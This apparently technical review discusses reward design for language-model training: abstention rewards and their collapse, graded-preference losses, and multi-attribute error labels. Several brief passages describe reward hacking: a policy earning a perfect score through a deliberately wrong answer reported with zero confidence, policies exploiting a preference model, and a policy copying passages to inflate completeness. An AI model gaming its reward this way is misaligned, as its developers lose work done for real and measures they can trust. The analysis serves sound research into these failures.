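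They trace the problem to groups like the one above, which contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these are the most common groups that contain both abstentions and other responses. Shrinking the gap between the two rewards wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* why the policy then has trouble recovering. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from the model it started as and should pull it back towards answering. Let p be the probability that the policy answers. In their analysis, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty are both multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Both gradients therefore fade as p approaches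 0, and the KL penalty does little to restore answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

The collapse happens only if answering every training question would lose points on average and the model uses the same parameters for hard and easy questions, so that what it learns from the hard ones also affects the easy ones. Che and colleagues built such a training set and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on it three times. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering 500 held-out questions of a kind it was good at fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it still got 94–97% right when forced to answer. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

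A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 updates and then recovered. That was a single run, so it is weak evidence of how often larger models recover.

Group normalisation adds a separate problem because it can remove the effect of the penalty size the developer chose. Suppose seven attempts abstain and one answers, with a penalty of 9 for errors. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, the same as with a penalty of 1. The developer wanted the model to answer only when it was more than 90% confident, but in groups like this training favours answering above 50%.

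The good results with the three-way reward are consistent with this. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, so normalisation had nothing to erase, and with retrieved documents their untrained Llama model was right more often than wrong. Even a model that loses points on average by answering may not learn to abstain on every question. Without documents, their untrained Qwen model was wrong on 48.1% of CRAG questions and right on 30.6%. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions and got roughly three quarters of those right.

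### Repairs

Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the other attempts in the group. If at least one attempt is right, the model can evidently answer the question, so "I don't know" gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If no attempt is right, "I don't know" gets +1. To avoid the trap, they first use an ordinary right/wrong reward for half the questions, then switch to the new rule for all of them. When the first stage used only the right/wrong reward, the policy stopped abstaining and never resumed.

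| Reward (Llama 3.1, Natural Questions) | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Gao and colleagues | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

This recovers many right answers but also adds some wrong ones. The tradeoff is worse for Qwen 2.5, where right answers rose from 11.9% to 26.3% and wrong ones from 5.1% to 24.2%. If a wrong answer counts against the model as much as a right one counts for it, the fixed reward is better there. One reason may be that a single lucky attempt is enough for the reward to penalise abstention. If the model gets a question right only 20% of the time, eight answers have an 83% chance of including a right one.

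Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *TIAR* that the three-way reward fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the question is. They measure difficulty by p̂, the share of right answers among the attempts that didn't abstain, and add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. They add it after normalisation because changing the reward itself shifted the group's mean and weakened the signal for right answers, which lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

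The correction leaves the threshold unchanged. It is positive when p̂ is below 50% and negative when p̂ is above, so it reinforces the direction in which the old reward already pushed. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the kind of group Gao and colleagues blame for the trap, it raises the advantage of abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73. The results are also modest. In a single training run, the method beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 36% of the time.

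The repair in Che and colleagues' paper is more radical: take "I don't know" away during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence, k, between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (Y − k)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use because an honest probability gives the best expected result. The weight α should be above 1. To see why some weight is necessary, take a question that the model gets right 30% of the time. With α at 0, an honest report of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns a perfect 1. With α at 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 and sabotage still earns 1.

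The developer sets the confidence threshold after training and can change it without retraining, perhaps using 50% for a trivia game and 90% for drug doses. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a small added readout of the model's internal state, so we don't yet know whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

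### Two labels with the line moved

Training can stop punishing "I don't know" without a third label. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) keeps two labels and counts abstention as good. A second language model compares each reply with documents from the web and scores it 0 if any part contradicts them and 1 otherwise. An honest "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. This table gives the advantage of each abstention in two groups of eight.

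| Group | Only right answers earn 1 | Anything without an error earns 1 | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrong, two abstaining | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Six right, two abstaining | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

The relocated binary label gives the same training signal as three labels when the model doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't discourage abstaining when the model does know. In the formula above, r_abs is 1 and c is 0, so the threshold is 100%, and a policy that always abstained would earn a perfect score.

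After training, Qwen3-8B still answered many questions. It abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On the PopQA questions it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% before training. On GPQA its accuracy was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. Training hadn't reduced its knowledge, since it did slightly better than before when Chen and colleagues made it answer every question. When it was free to abstain, the number of right answers fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

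The KL penalty discouraged the policy from replacing right answers with "I don't know", which the reward alone did not do. Such a replacement earns no extra reward and moves the policy away from its starting point, which the KL term penalizes. When the penalty was too weak, the policy drifted into very short, uninformative replies. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

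The binary reward even did better than a finer one based on the share of claims that the documents supported. The finer reward cut false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, while the binary reward cut them to 37.5%. The finer reward also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, because the model learned to pad its answers with vague or irrelevant truths. With the binary reward, the score was almost unchanged at 53.9.

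So where the line falls matters more than the number of labels. Moving it took Granite from never abstaining to always abstaining with three labels, and made Qwen3 far more cautious with two. Even Gao and colleagues' method uses only two reward values within any one group. A third value makes it possible to control the threshold. A reward with two values can set it only at 0% or 100%, and anything in between depends on something else, such as the KL penalty.

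A single penalty for errors still treats all wrong answers alike, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge when they call right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". With c at 9, the policy should be 90% sure before it names either a film's director or a lethal dose, even though a mistake about the dose could do far more harm.

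## Grading how much worse one output is

To distinguish a bad answer from a worse one, a developer can ask raters which of two outputs is better and whether it is slightly better, better or much better. A correct answer might then be rated slightly better than a near miss and much better than an answer that recommends a lethal dose.

### Collecting the grades

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset is a common public source of such grades. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five labellers compare two chatbot replies to each prompt and choose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They offered no tie because they wanted labellers to look for small differences. Labellers could mark a pair as "neither response is valid" when both replies were too bad to compare, but the researchers left those marks out of the data.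 The dataset is therefore most likely to lack grades for pairs of serious failures, where a developer worried about merged failures needs them most.

Labellers often disagreed. Their raw grades scored 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest grades for each pair, averaged them, and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were far apart. Agreement rose to 0.843, though keeping the closest grades would also make random grades agree more. They also dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the total, which left 7,118 pairs.

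### Three adjustments to the usual loss

The Bradley–Terry loss is −ln σ(d), where d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, so it does not depend on the grade. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three ways developers have added the grade to the loss.

Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m:

loss = −ln σ(d − m)

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for outputs rated "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Training pushes the two outputs' rewards apart strongly until the gap exceeds the margin, then progressively less.

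Wang and colleagues moved m outside the logarithm:

loss = −m ln σ(d)

Multiplying each pair's loss by m, where m is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better", is like putting three copies of a "much better" pair into the data. The model learns more from that pair, but the loss doesn't specify how far apart the two outputs' scores should be.

Apple's language-model team used soft labels, which turn each grade into a probability p that the winner really is better:

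loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

Typical values of p are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The loss is smallest when d = ln[p/(1 − p)], which gives gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 for these four grades. Unlike the other two methods, this one can shrink a gap that is too wide for its grade.

All three require someone to choose the numbers. Wang and colleagues used weights of 3, 2 and 1, while INF-ORM, another reward model, used 10, 3 and 1. A "much better" pair therefore counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one under the first set of weights and ten times as much under the second. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adapted the steeper weights to outputs already sorted into good, normal and bad. A good output paired with a bad one gets a weight of 10, and a pair of bad outputs gets a weight of 1, so a lethal dose paired with a near miss would get the smallest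 weight if both were labeled "bad".

### Learning where each grade begins

Afsharrad and colleagues replace the hand-picked numbers with thresholds that the model learns. Their method is the ordered-logit model, which statisticians have long used for survey answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". It assumes that a labeller perceives the reward difference with some random error and then reports the grade whose interval contains the result. The probability of a grade that covers the interval from a to b is

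P(grade) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

Suppose "slightly better" begins at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, with the same thresholds in the negative direction for the other output. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the grade is "about the same". If the reward difference is 2, the probabilities are:

| Grade | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 1 − σ(1) | 27% |
| Better | σ(1) − σ(−0.5) | 35% |
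| Slightly better | σ(−0.5) − σ(−1.5) | 20% |
| About the same | σ(−1.5) − σ(−2.5) | 11% |
| Any grade for the other output | σ(−2.5) | 8% |

The loss is −ln of the probability of the grade the labeller gave. Here it is 1.04 if the grade was "better" and 1.63 if it was "slightly better". Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together to make the observed grades more probable.

The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes a gap of 2 to widen (+) or narrow (−) during a training step.

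| Loss | "Much better" | "Better" | "Slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Margin (3, 2, 1) | +0.73 | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| Scaled (3, 2, 1) | +0.36 | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Soft label (0.95, 0.85, 0.75) | +0.07 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Ordered logit (0.5, 1.5, 3) | +0.73 | +0.11 | −0.44 |

The margin and scaled losses keep widening the gap between two outputs' rewards, even when the label is only "slightly better" and the gap is already too large. The ordered-logit loss narrows the gap in that case, which a developer needs if the size of a reward is to reflect how much better one output is than another.

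Learned thresholds can grow without limit. The "better" pair above has a gap of 2, between thresholds of 1.5 and 3, which gives its label a probability of 35%. Doubling every reward and threshold keeps the pair in the same interval but raises that probability to 61%, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair falls in its correct interval, scaling everything up always lowers the loss, so there is no best finite solution. In their runs without a remedy, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

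The remedy is regularisation, which here adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The best value of λ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and the data, so the method still needs one hand-picked number, instead of one per grade. At λ = 0.1 the thresholds moved in sudden jumps. The rewards were unreliable during these jumps, so the researchers excluded models saved at those moments.

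### Results with three base models

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from Llama, Mistral and Zephyr, three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. The table shows average scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score.

| Data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit |
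|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

The ordered-logit model scores highest in three of the six rows. The scaled loss scores highest in both Mistral rows, and soft labels score highest in one of the Zephyr rows, almost four points above the ordered-logit model. Averaged over all six rows, the ordered-logit model leads the scaled loss by a little under two points. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it beats the three older losses in four of six cases and scores below the margin loss in the other two.

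Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and a separate experiment suggests how much such runs vary. Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted HelpSteer2 grades by moving them up or down one level. With 75% of the grades moved, the Llama model scored 80.8, and with all of them moved it scored 84.6, slightly more than with clean grades. More corruption shouldn't help, so differences of three or four points in the table may be chance. The experiment also shows that RewardBench results depend little on exact grades, since the benchmark tests only which reply scores higher.

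A better test of the grades is to predict them for new pairs. On 448 HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordered-logit model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the best older method and an expected 14.3% for random guessing among the seven possible grades. Its prediction was within one grade for 72.5% of pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best of the older methods.

The older losses don't produce grades, so the researchers fitted thresholds to those models afterwards. They used the training pairs, where a model's reward gaps are usually wider than on new pairs. The margin model got 29.2% of grades exactly right on the training pairs, and it might have kept more of that accuracy on new pairs if its thresholds had been fitted on pairs outside the training set. The ordered-logit model's accuracy also halved on new pairs, from 60.2% on the training pairs, so even the best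 method here recovers the grade only roughly.

### Error sizes and reward units

Those comparisons are all between methods that use grades. For Llama on HelpSteer2, Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a plain Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the grades. It scored the worse reply higher in 433 RewardBench pairs, while the ordered-logit model did so in 282, or 35% fewer. The average margin by which the worse reply outscored the better one in these errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. They describe this 87% reduction as far more dramatic than the drop in the number of errors, because confident errors can badly mislead the policy.

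The 87% reduction is hard to interpret because each margin was measured in the model's own reward units, and the two models were never put on a common scale. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered-logit model's rewards small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's rewards. Dividing every reward in the plain model by 7.6 would produce the same 87% reduction without changing any ranking. The largest errors were about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the other, roughly five times the average in both cases, as one would expect if the models differed mostly in units. GRPO would cancel a difference in units anyway, since it divides by the standard deviation of the group.

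The 35% reduction in errors doesn't depend on units. To judge how large the errors were, the researchers could have divided each one by the model's typical reward gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences. Doubling every reward doesn't change this correlation. Computing it exactly requires the true values, which researchers know in simulations but rarely for chatbot replies.

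### Grades against plain winner labels

Other experiments that include a plain winner label find smaller gains. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss.

| Loss | RewardBench overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The margin loss did not improve the overall score, and the scaled loss raised it by 1.2 points. Both raised the safety score and lowered the reasoning score. That could suit a developer whose main concern is harmful replies, but these results also come from single runs.

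Kaufmann and colleagues ran their chatbot experiment 30 times for each method. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of replies and called their preference "slight" or "clear". Labellers may use these words differently, so the method ranks comparisons by strength only within each labeller's work. The stated grades raised the score on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points over plain labels, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

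Measuring strength by how many of the four labellers agreed gave a gain of 3.0 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the plain one. But this method requires four labels per pair, and, as described earlier, labellers agree as readily about an obvious spelling mistake as about a dangerous dose.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) adds margins to DPO, which trains the policy directly. A separate reward model compared replies to 800 HelpSteer3 prompts from a policy trained with margins and one trained by ordinary DPO. The policy trained with margins won 50.6% of the time at 1 billion parameters, which is no better than a tie, and 54.8% at 8 billion.

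The full method had a win rate of 65.3% with the larger model. It also divides each reply's implicit reward by the reply's length and learns how sharply to penalise errors on each prompt. Without the per-prompt learning, the win rate fell to 56.6%. SimPO, an existing method that adjusts for length but ignores the grades, had a win rate of 58.9%. So most of the improvement over ordinary DPO doesn't seem to come from the grades alone.

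### When dropping the grades helps

*When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that ignoring the grades can give a more accurate ranking. It analyses the counting method, which adds up many people's votes on the same two items. "Much better" might count as 3 votes and "slightly better" as 1 when grades are used, while every vote counts as 1 when they are ignored.

In their model, each voter in effect picks a winner and, independently, decides how large a grade to give. The better item is more likely to win, but the size of the grade doesn't depend on how far apart the items are. The size is therefore pure noise, and adding up the grades lets a few voters who give extreme grades outweigh the rest.

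For example, suppose 60% of voters prefer the better item. On either side, 60% of voters say "slightly", 30% say "better" and 10% say "much better". After 100 votes, the chance of ranking the two items wrongly is approximately:

| Votes count as | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1 each | 2.1% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 3.2% |
| 1, 3 or 10 | 8.3% |

Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the binary count always has less error than the graded count once there are enough votes, and that its error becomes negligible by comparison. The proof assumes that no vote is a tie. With few votes the graded count can be more accurate, and in their simulations of two closely matched items, the binary count sometimes needed hundreds of votes to do better.

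The size of a grade carries information in some models but not in others. In the ordered-logit example, where the true difference is 2, "slightly better" is about 4 times as likely to go to the better output as to the worse one, and "much better" is about 40 times as likely. A large grade is therefore much stronger evidence than a small one, and discarding the size wastes information. In Xu and colleagues' model, the two ratios are equal, so the size adds no evidence about which output is better.

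HelpSteer2 looks more like the first case. Its labellers also rated how helpful each reply was on a five-point scale. Among pairs with a strong preference, 93.4% had helpfulness ratings three or four points apart, while most pairs with a slight preference had ratings one point apart. If the size of a grade were independent of the true gap, the rating differences should be similar in both groups. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same people gave both the ratings and the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), which treats each grade as a number between 0 and 1, also found that finer grades produced more accurate reward models.

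Xu and colleagues support their view with evidence from real data. They turned film ratings from the website MovieLens into comparisons, then used 70% of the comparisons between two films to predict the rest. Counting wins predicted the remaining preferences more accurately than adding up rating differences. This may be because adding differences gives more weight to a viewer who uses the whole scale from 1 to 5 than to one who only gives 3s and 4s. Ranking strength within each person's answers, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, would reduce that problem.

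The film test scores only the direction of each preference, and the theorem covers only the order of the items. A reward model often also needs to capture how much better one output is, since a policy may have to choose between frequent small failures and rare large ones. It also learns from thousands of different pairs with a few labels each, whereas the theorem requires many votes on the same pair. The warning about noise still applies to the scaled loss, because if a labeller marks the wrong reply as "much better", a weight of 10 makes that mistake count as much as ten correct "slightly better" labels.

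### Keeping only the strong preferences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used preference strength to choose which pairs to train on. Most pairs receive a single vote, which enters the data as a certain win even if the reply would win only 60% of repeated votes. They argue that pairs with a large preference difference should give a more accurate training signal, because the mismatch is smaller when the true win rate is close to 100%.

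They had no human grades, so they trained a first reward model on all the pairs, measured the gap between the scores it gave the two replies in each pair, and trained a second reward model on the pairs with the widest gaps. They then used the second model to train a policy. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's reply to the winning reply in the test data, using the best-performing share of pairs for each method.

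| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |

Dropping the weak pairs gained six to nine points over using a random subset. When Lin and colleagues kept less than half of the data, performance generally fell again, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. In the Llama 2 tests, the second reward models were about as accurate as the others at picking the better reply, but they gave wider score gaps. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a policy can learn faster from more widely spread scores.

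This filter has a serious weakness when different failures share one bad label, because it measures differences using the scores of a first reward model trained on binary labels. If that model gives a reply with a lethal dose almost the same score as a near miss, the filter will discard the pair as uninformative. Human grades could prevent this, and so could a rule that keeps every pair with an unsafe reply.

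### What a single scale can't record

Even perfectly accurate grades don't distinguish between failures that fall in the top grade. In the ordered-logit example, "much better" covers every difference above 3, so a failure that is 10 times as bad as a delay and one that is 1,000 times as bad can get the same grade. Adding a grade above "much better" would help, and stated amounts of money have no upper limit.

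Adding more grades to the scale wouldn't show what went wrong. A reply in the wrong language and a reply with a lethal dose might both be "much worse" than a good answer, but fixing the first takes more training examples in the right language, while fixing the second takes a safety rule. A developer who sees the number of "much worse" grades rise can't tell which problem to work on.

A single scale also hides disagreements about priorities. Suppose one program is fast but sometimes deletes a user's files, and another is slow but safe. Two labellers who care most about speed call the fast one slightly better, and a third who cares most about safety calls the slow one slightly better. Under HelpSteer2's rules, their average rounds to zero. The pair then drops out of the training data, even though all three may agree about which program is faster and which deletes files.

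## Labelling what kind of error an output contains

With multi-attribute labels, the three labellers in the last example could have labelled the first program as fast but destructive and the second as slow but safe. A reward model can then learn to predict each attribute separately.

### Marking three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this on questions that need answers several sentences long. They gave a small language model, T5-large, each question with some Wikipedia passages, and annotators highlighted what was wrong with its answers.

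| Kind of error | What gets a reward | Reward | Weight | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 83% |
| False or unsupported by the passages | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score | 0.3 | 85% |

Two annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so the rewards apply to whole sentences or to parts of sentences separated by commas or semicolons. Some of the agreement between annotators is due to chance. About 75% of the answers lacked information, so two people randomly marking 75% of answers as incomplete would agree 62.5% of the time.

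Each kind of error has its own reward model. The first two classify pieces of text as faulty or not. The third learns from pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss, which of the two leaves out less. During training, the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_kj) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β ln[P(token) / P₀(token)]

Here x is the question, y is the answer, k is the kind of error and j is the segment number. T_kj is the last token of that segment, and 1(…) equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so the segment's reward is added there. The weight w_k sets how much errors of kind k count. The last term is the KL penalty, where P is the current policy and P₀ is the starting model.

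In the paper's illustration, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer first falsely claims that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for being false. The second gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for being correct, and the whole answer gets another +0.3 for completeness. A preference model gives the same answer a single score of −0.35 at the end, which doesn't identify the sentence that needs changing.

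These labels record the kind of error but not its severity, so a developer who wants to penalize dangerous falsehoods more heavily must add a severity grade or label them as a separate kind of error.

### Fewer errors of each kind

As a baseline, Wu and colleagues had the same workers compare four answers to each question in pairs and trained an ordinary preference model on the results. The table gives scores on 948 test questions.

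| Training | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| One preference model | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Three error models | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores come from the three error models, so they favour the policy trained with those models. But human annotators who checked 200 answers also found fewer errors of every kind from that policy than from the one trained on preferences. They judged the first policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. A gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

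The annotators' overall verdict was closer. They preferred the answer from the policy with three error models 30.5% of the time and the other policy's answer 24.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Chance would produce a gap at least that large almost 30% of the time. But even a draw would be a respectable result for the error models, because the preference model was trained on this kind of verdict, while the error labels didn't record which answer was better.

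Both labelling tasks took about 6 minutes per question, in which a worker either marked and corrected one answer or compared four. Marking errors therefore took about four times as long per answer, but it was still the better use of time here, perhaps because the resulting labels were easier to learn. The completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs and the preference model in 57.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two models were tested on different pairs, though. An automatic rule derived the completeness pairs from the corrected answers, and a rule is more consistent than a person weighing several faults at once.

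### Does the gain come from kind or from location?

Highlighting an error records both what went wrong and where. Wu and colleagues' other experiment has only one kind of error, so it shows the effect of location alone. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without producing toxic text, using Perspective, an existing toxicity detector, as the reward model. One version got a single reward for the finished text. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence.

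Suppose a text's toxicity is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.5 after three. If an empty text scores 0, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, while the single reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two totals always differ by 1, so they rank finished texts identically, but only the sentence rewards show that the second sentence added most of the toxicity.

The toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over all prompts, fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Part of the difference between the two rewards may come from the KL penalty, which was three times as strong with the single reward. Wu and colleagues found that stronger penalties leave more toxicity. But a stronger penalty should also keep the text more fluent, and the text was more fluent with sentence rewards.

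So location alone can produce a large gain. The question-answering experiment can't separate the effect of location from the effect of kind, because it had no run in which annotators marked faulty sentences without naming the kind of fault. The completeness reward comes closest to testing kind alone, because it arrives only at the end of an answer and so carries no information about location. Highlighting couldn't have caught missing facts, since they aren't in the text. Adding the completeness reward to the other two raised the completeness score from 0.123 to 0.266 on the development questions.

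### When the rewards compete

Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time. These scores are for the development questions.

| Rewards used | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
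| No factual reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which made its answers very complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the factual reward, it answered briefly, ignored the passages and made things up. Even with all three rewards, relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose.

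In the table, relevance and accuracy each became much worse than before training when their own reward was missing, because the other rewards pushed against them. A developer who labels correctness and speed but forgets file deletion may therefore end up with a program that deletes more files than it did before training.

### Ratings for the whole answer

It is cheaper to rate each attribute once per answer than to highlight errors. In HelpSteer2, the Nvidia dataset from the previous section, labellers also gave every reply a rating from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model with five outputs learns to predict them by minimising

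loss = Σ_k (predicted rating_k − actual rating_k)²

Training on more attributes didn't produce a better overall score. Wang and colleagues also trained their Llama model on these ratings, and it scored 92.4 on RewardBench with all five attributes and 93.0 with helpfulness alone. The scores reported earlier were 91.5 for plain winner labels and 92.7 for scaled grades. The best model, at 94.1, was trained first on helpfulness alone and then on graded comparisons.

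RewardBench doesn't test whether a reward model can identify why one reply is better. Two of the five attributes also don't measure errors, since a long or complex reply can be exactly what the user needs. The result is good evidence against collecting five ratings merely to rank replies, but it provides little evidence about whether separate ratings help a developer find a rare, serious failure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes the next dataset in the series, trained its conventional reward models on graded overall preferences.

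Attribute ratings may be more useful as a supplement. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to produce both a preference score and the five HelpSteer2 ratings from a shared internal representation. These are RewardBench scores for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Training | Preference score | Attribute ratings |
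|---|---|---|
| Separately | 64.2 | 55.8 |
| Together | 71.0 | 65.4 |

Some of this gain may come from more data, since the joint model was trained on 40,000 preference pairs as well as 20,000 rated replies. Its safety score rose most, from 66.2 to 81.1.

The joint model was also harder for a policy to exploit. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies against an ordinary preference model, the reward kept rising, but the replies eventually scored lower on a larger reward model used in place of human judgment. Under the joint model, both scores kept rising. The preference score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute ratings. The ratings therefore seem to help by shaping what the joint model learns, and a developer may not need them once it is trained.

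Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. It states that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute rating, assuming that preferences and average ratings tend to rise together. Even where that assumption holds, an average can hide the failure that matters most. For example, an answer that gives a lethal dose might be rated 0 on one attribute and 4 on four others. Its average of 3.2 would be higher than that of an answer rated 3 on all five.

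### What happens when attributes are collapsed

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced one of the most widely used public datasets with attribute ratings. GPT-4 rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Many developers use a binary version instead. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), that version labels the answer with the highest overall score "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected".

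Suppose the overall score is the average of the four ratings. An answer rated 2 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4.25 and beats an answer rated 4 for everything. Training on this pair then teaches the policy to prefer the less truthful answer. Picking the rejected answer at random also loses information, because that answer gets the same label whether it was the second best of the four or the worst.

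*Helpful or Safe?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined which values these binary labels contain by scoring both answers in 500 random pairs with other reward models.

| Scorer | Agreed with the binary label |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, general quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, general quality | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, safety output only | 45.2% |

The safety scorer agreed slightly less often than expected by chance (p = 0.033). The study concludes that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and that a developer who treats them as a universal measure of quality adopts that trade-off without knowing it.

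The numbers support a weaker claim, that the labels are closer to being unrelated to safety than to favouring dangerous answers. If they had consistently favoured dangerous answers, agreement would be far below 45%. Most random prompts probably raise no safety issue, and on those the safety scores may reflect something incidental, such as length or caution. A sample of risky prompts would be a stronger test.

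Keeping the four ratings separate wouldn't have solved the problem either, because none of them measures safety. Accurate, honest and complete bomb-making instructions could score 5 on all four.

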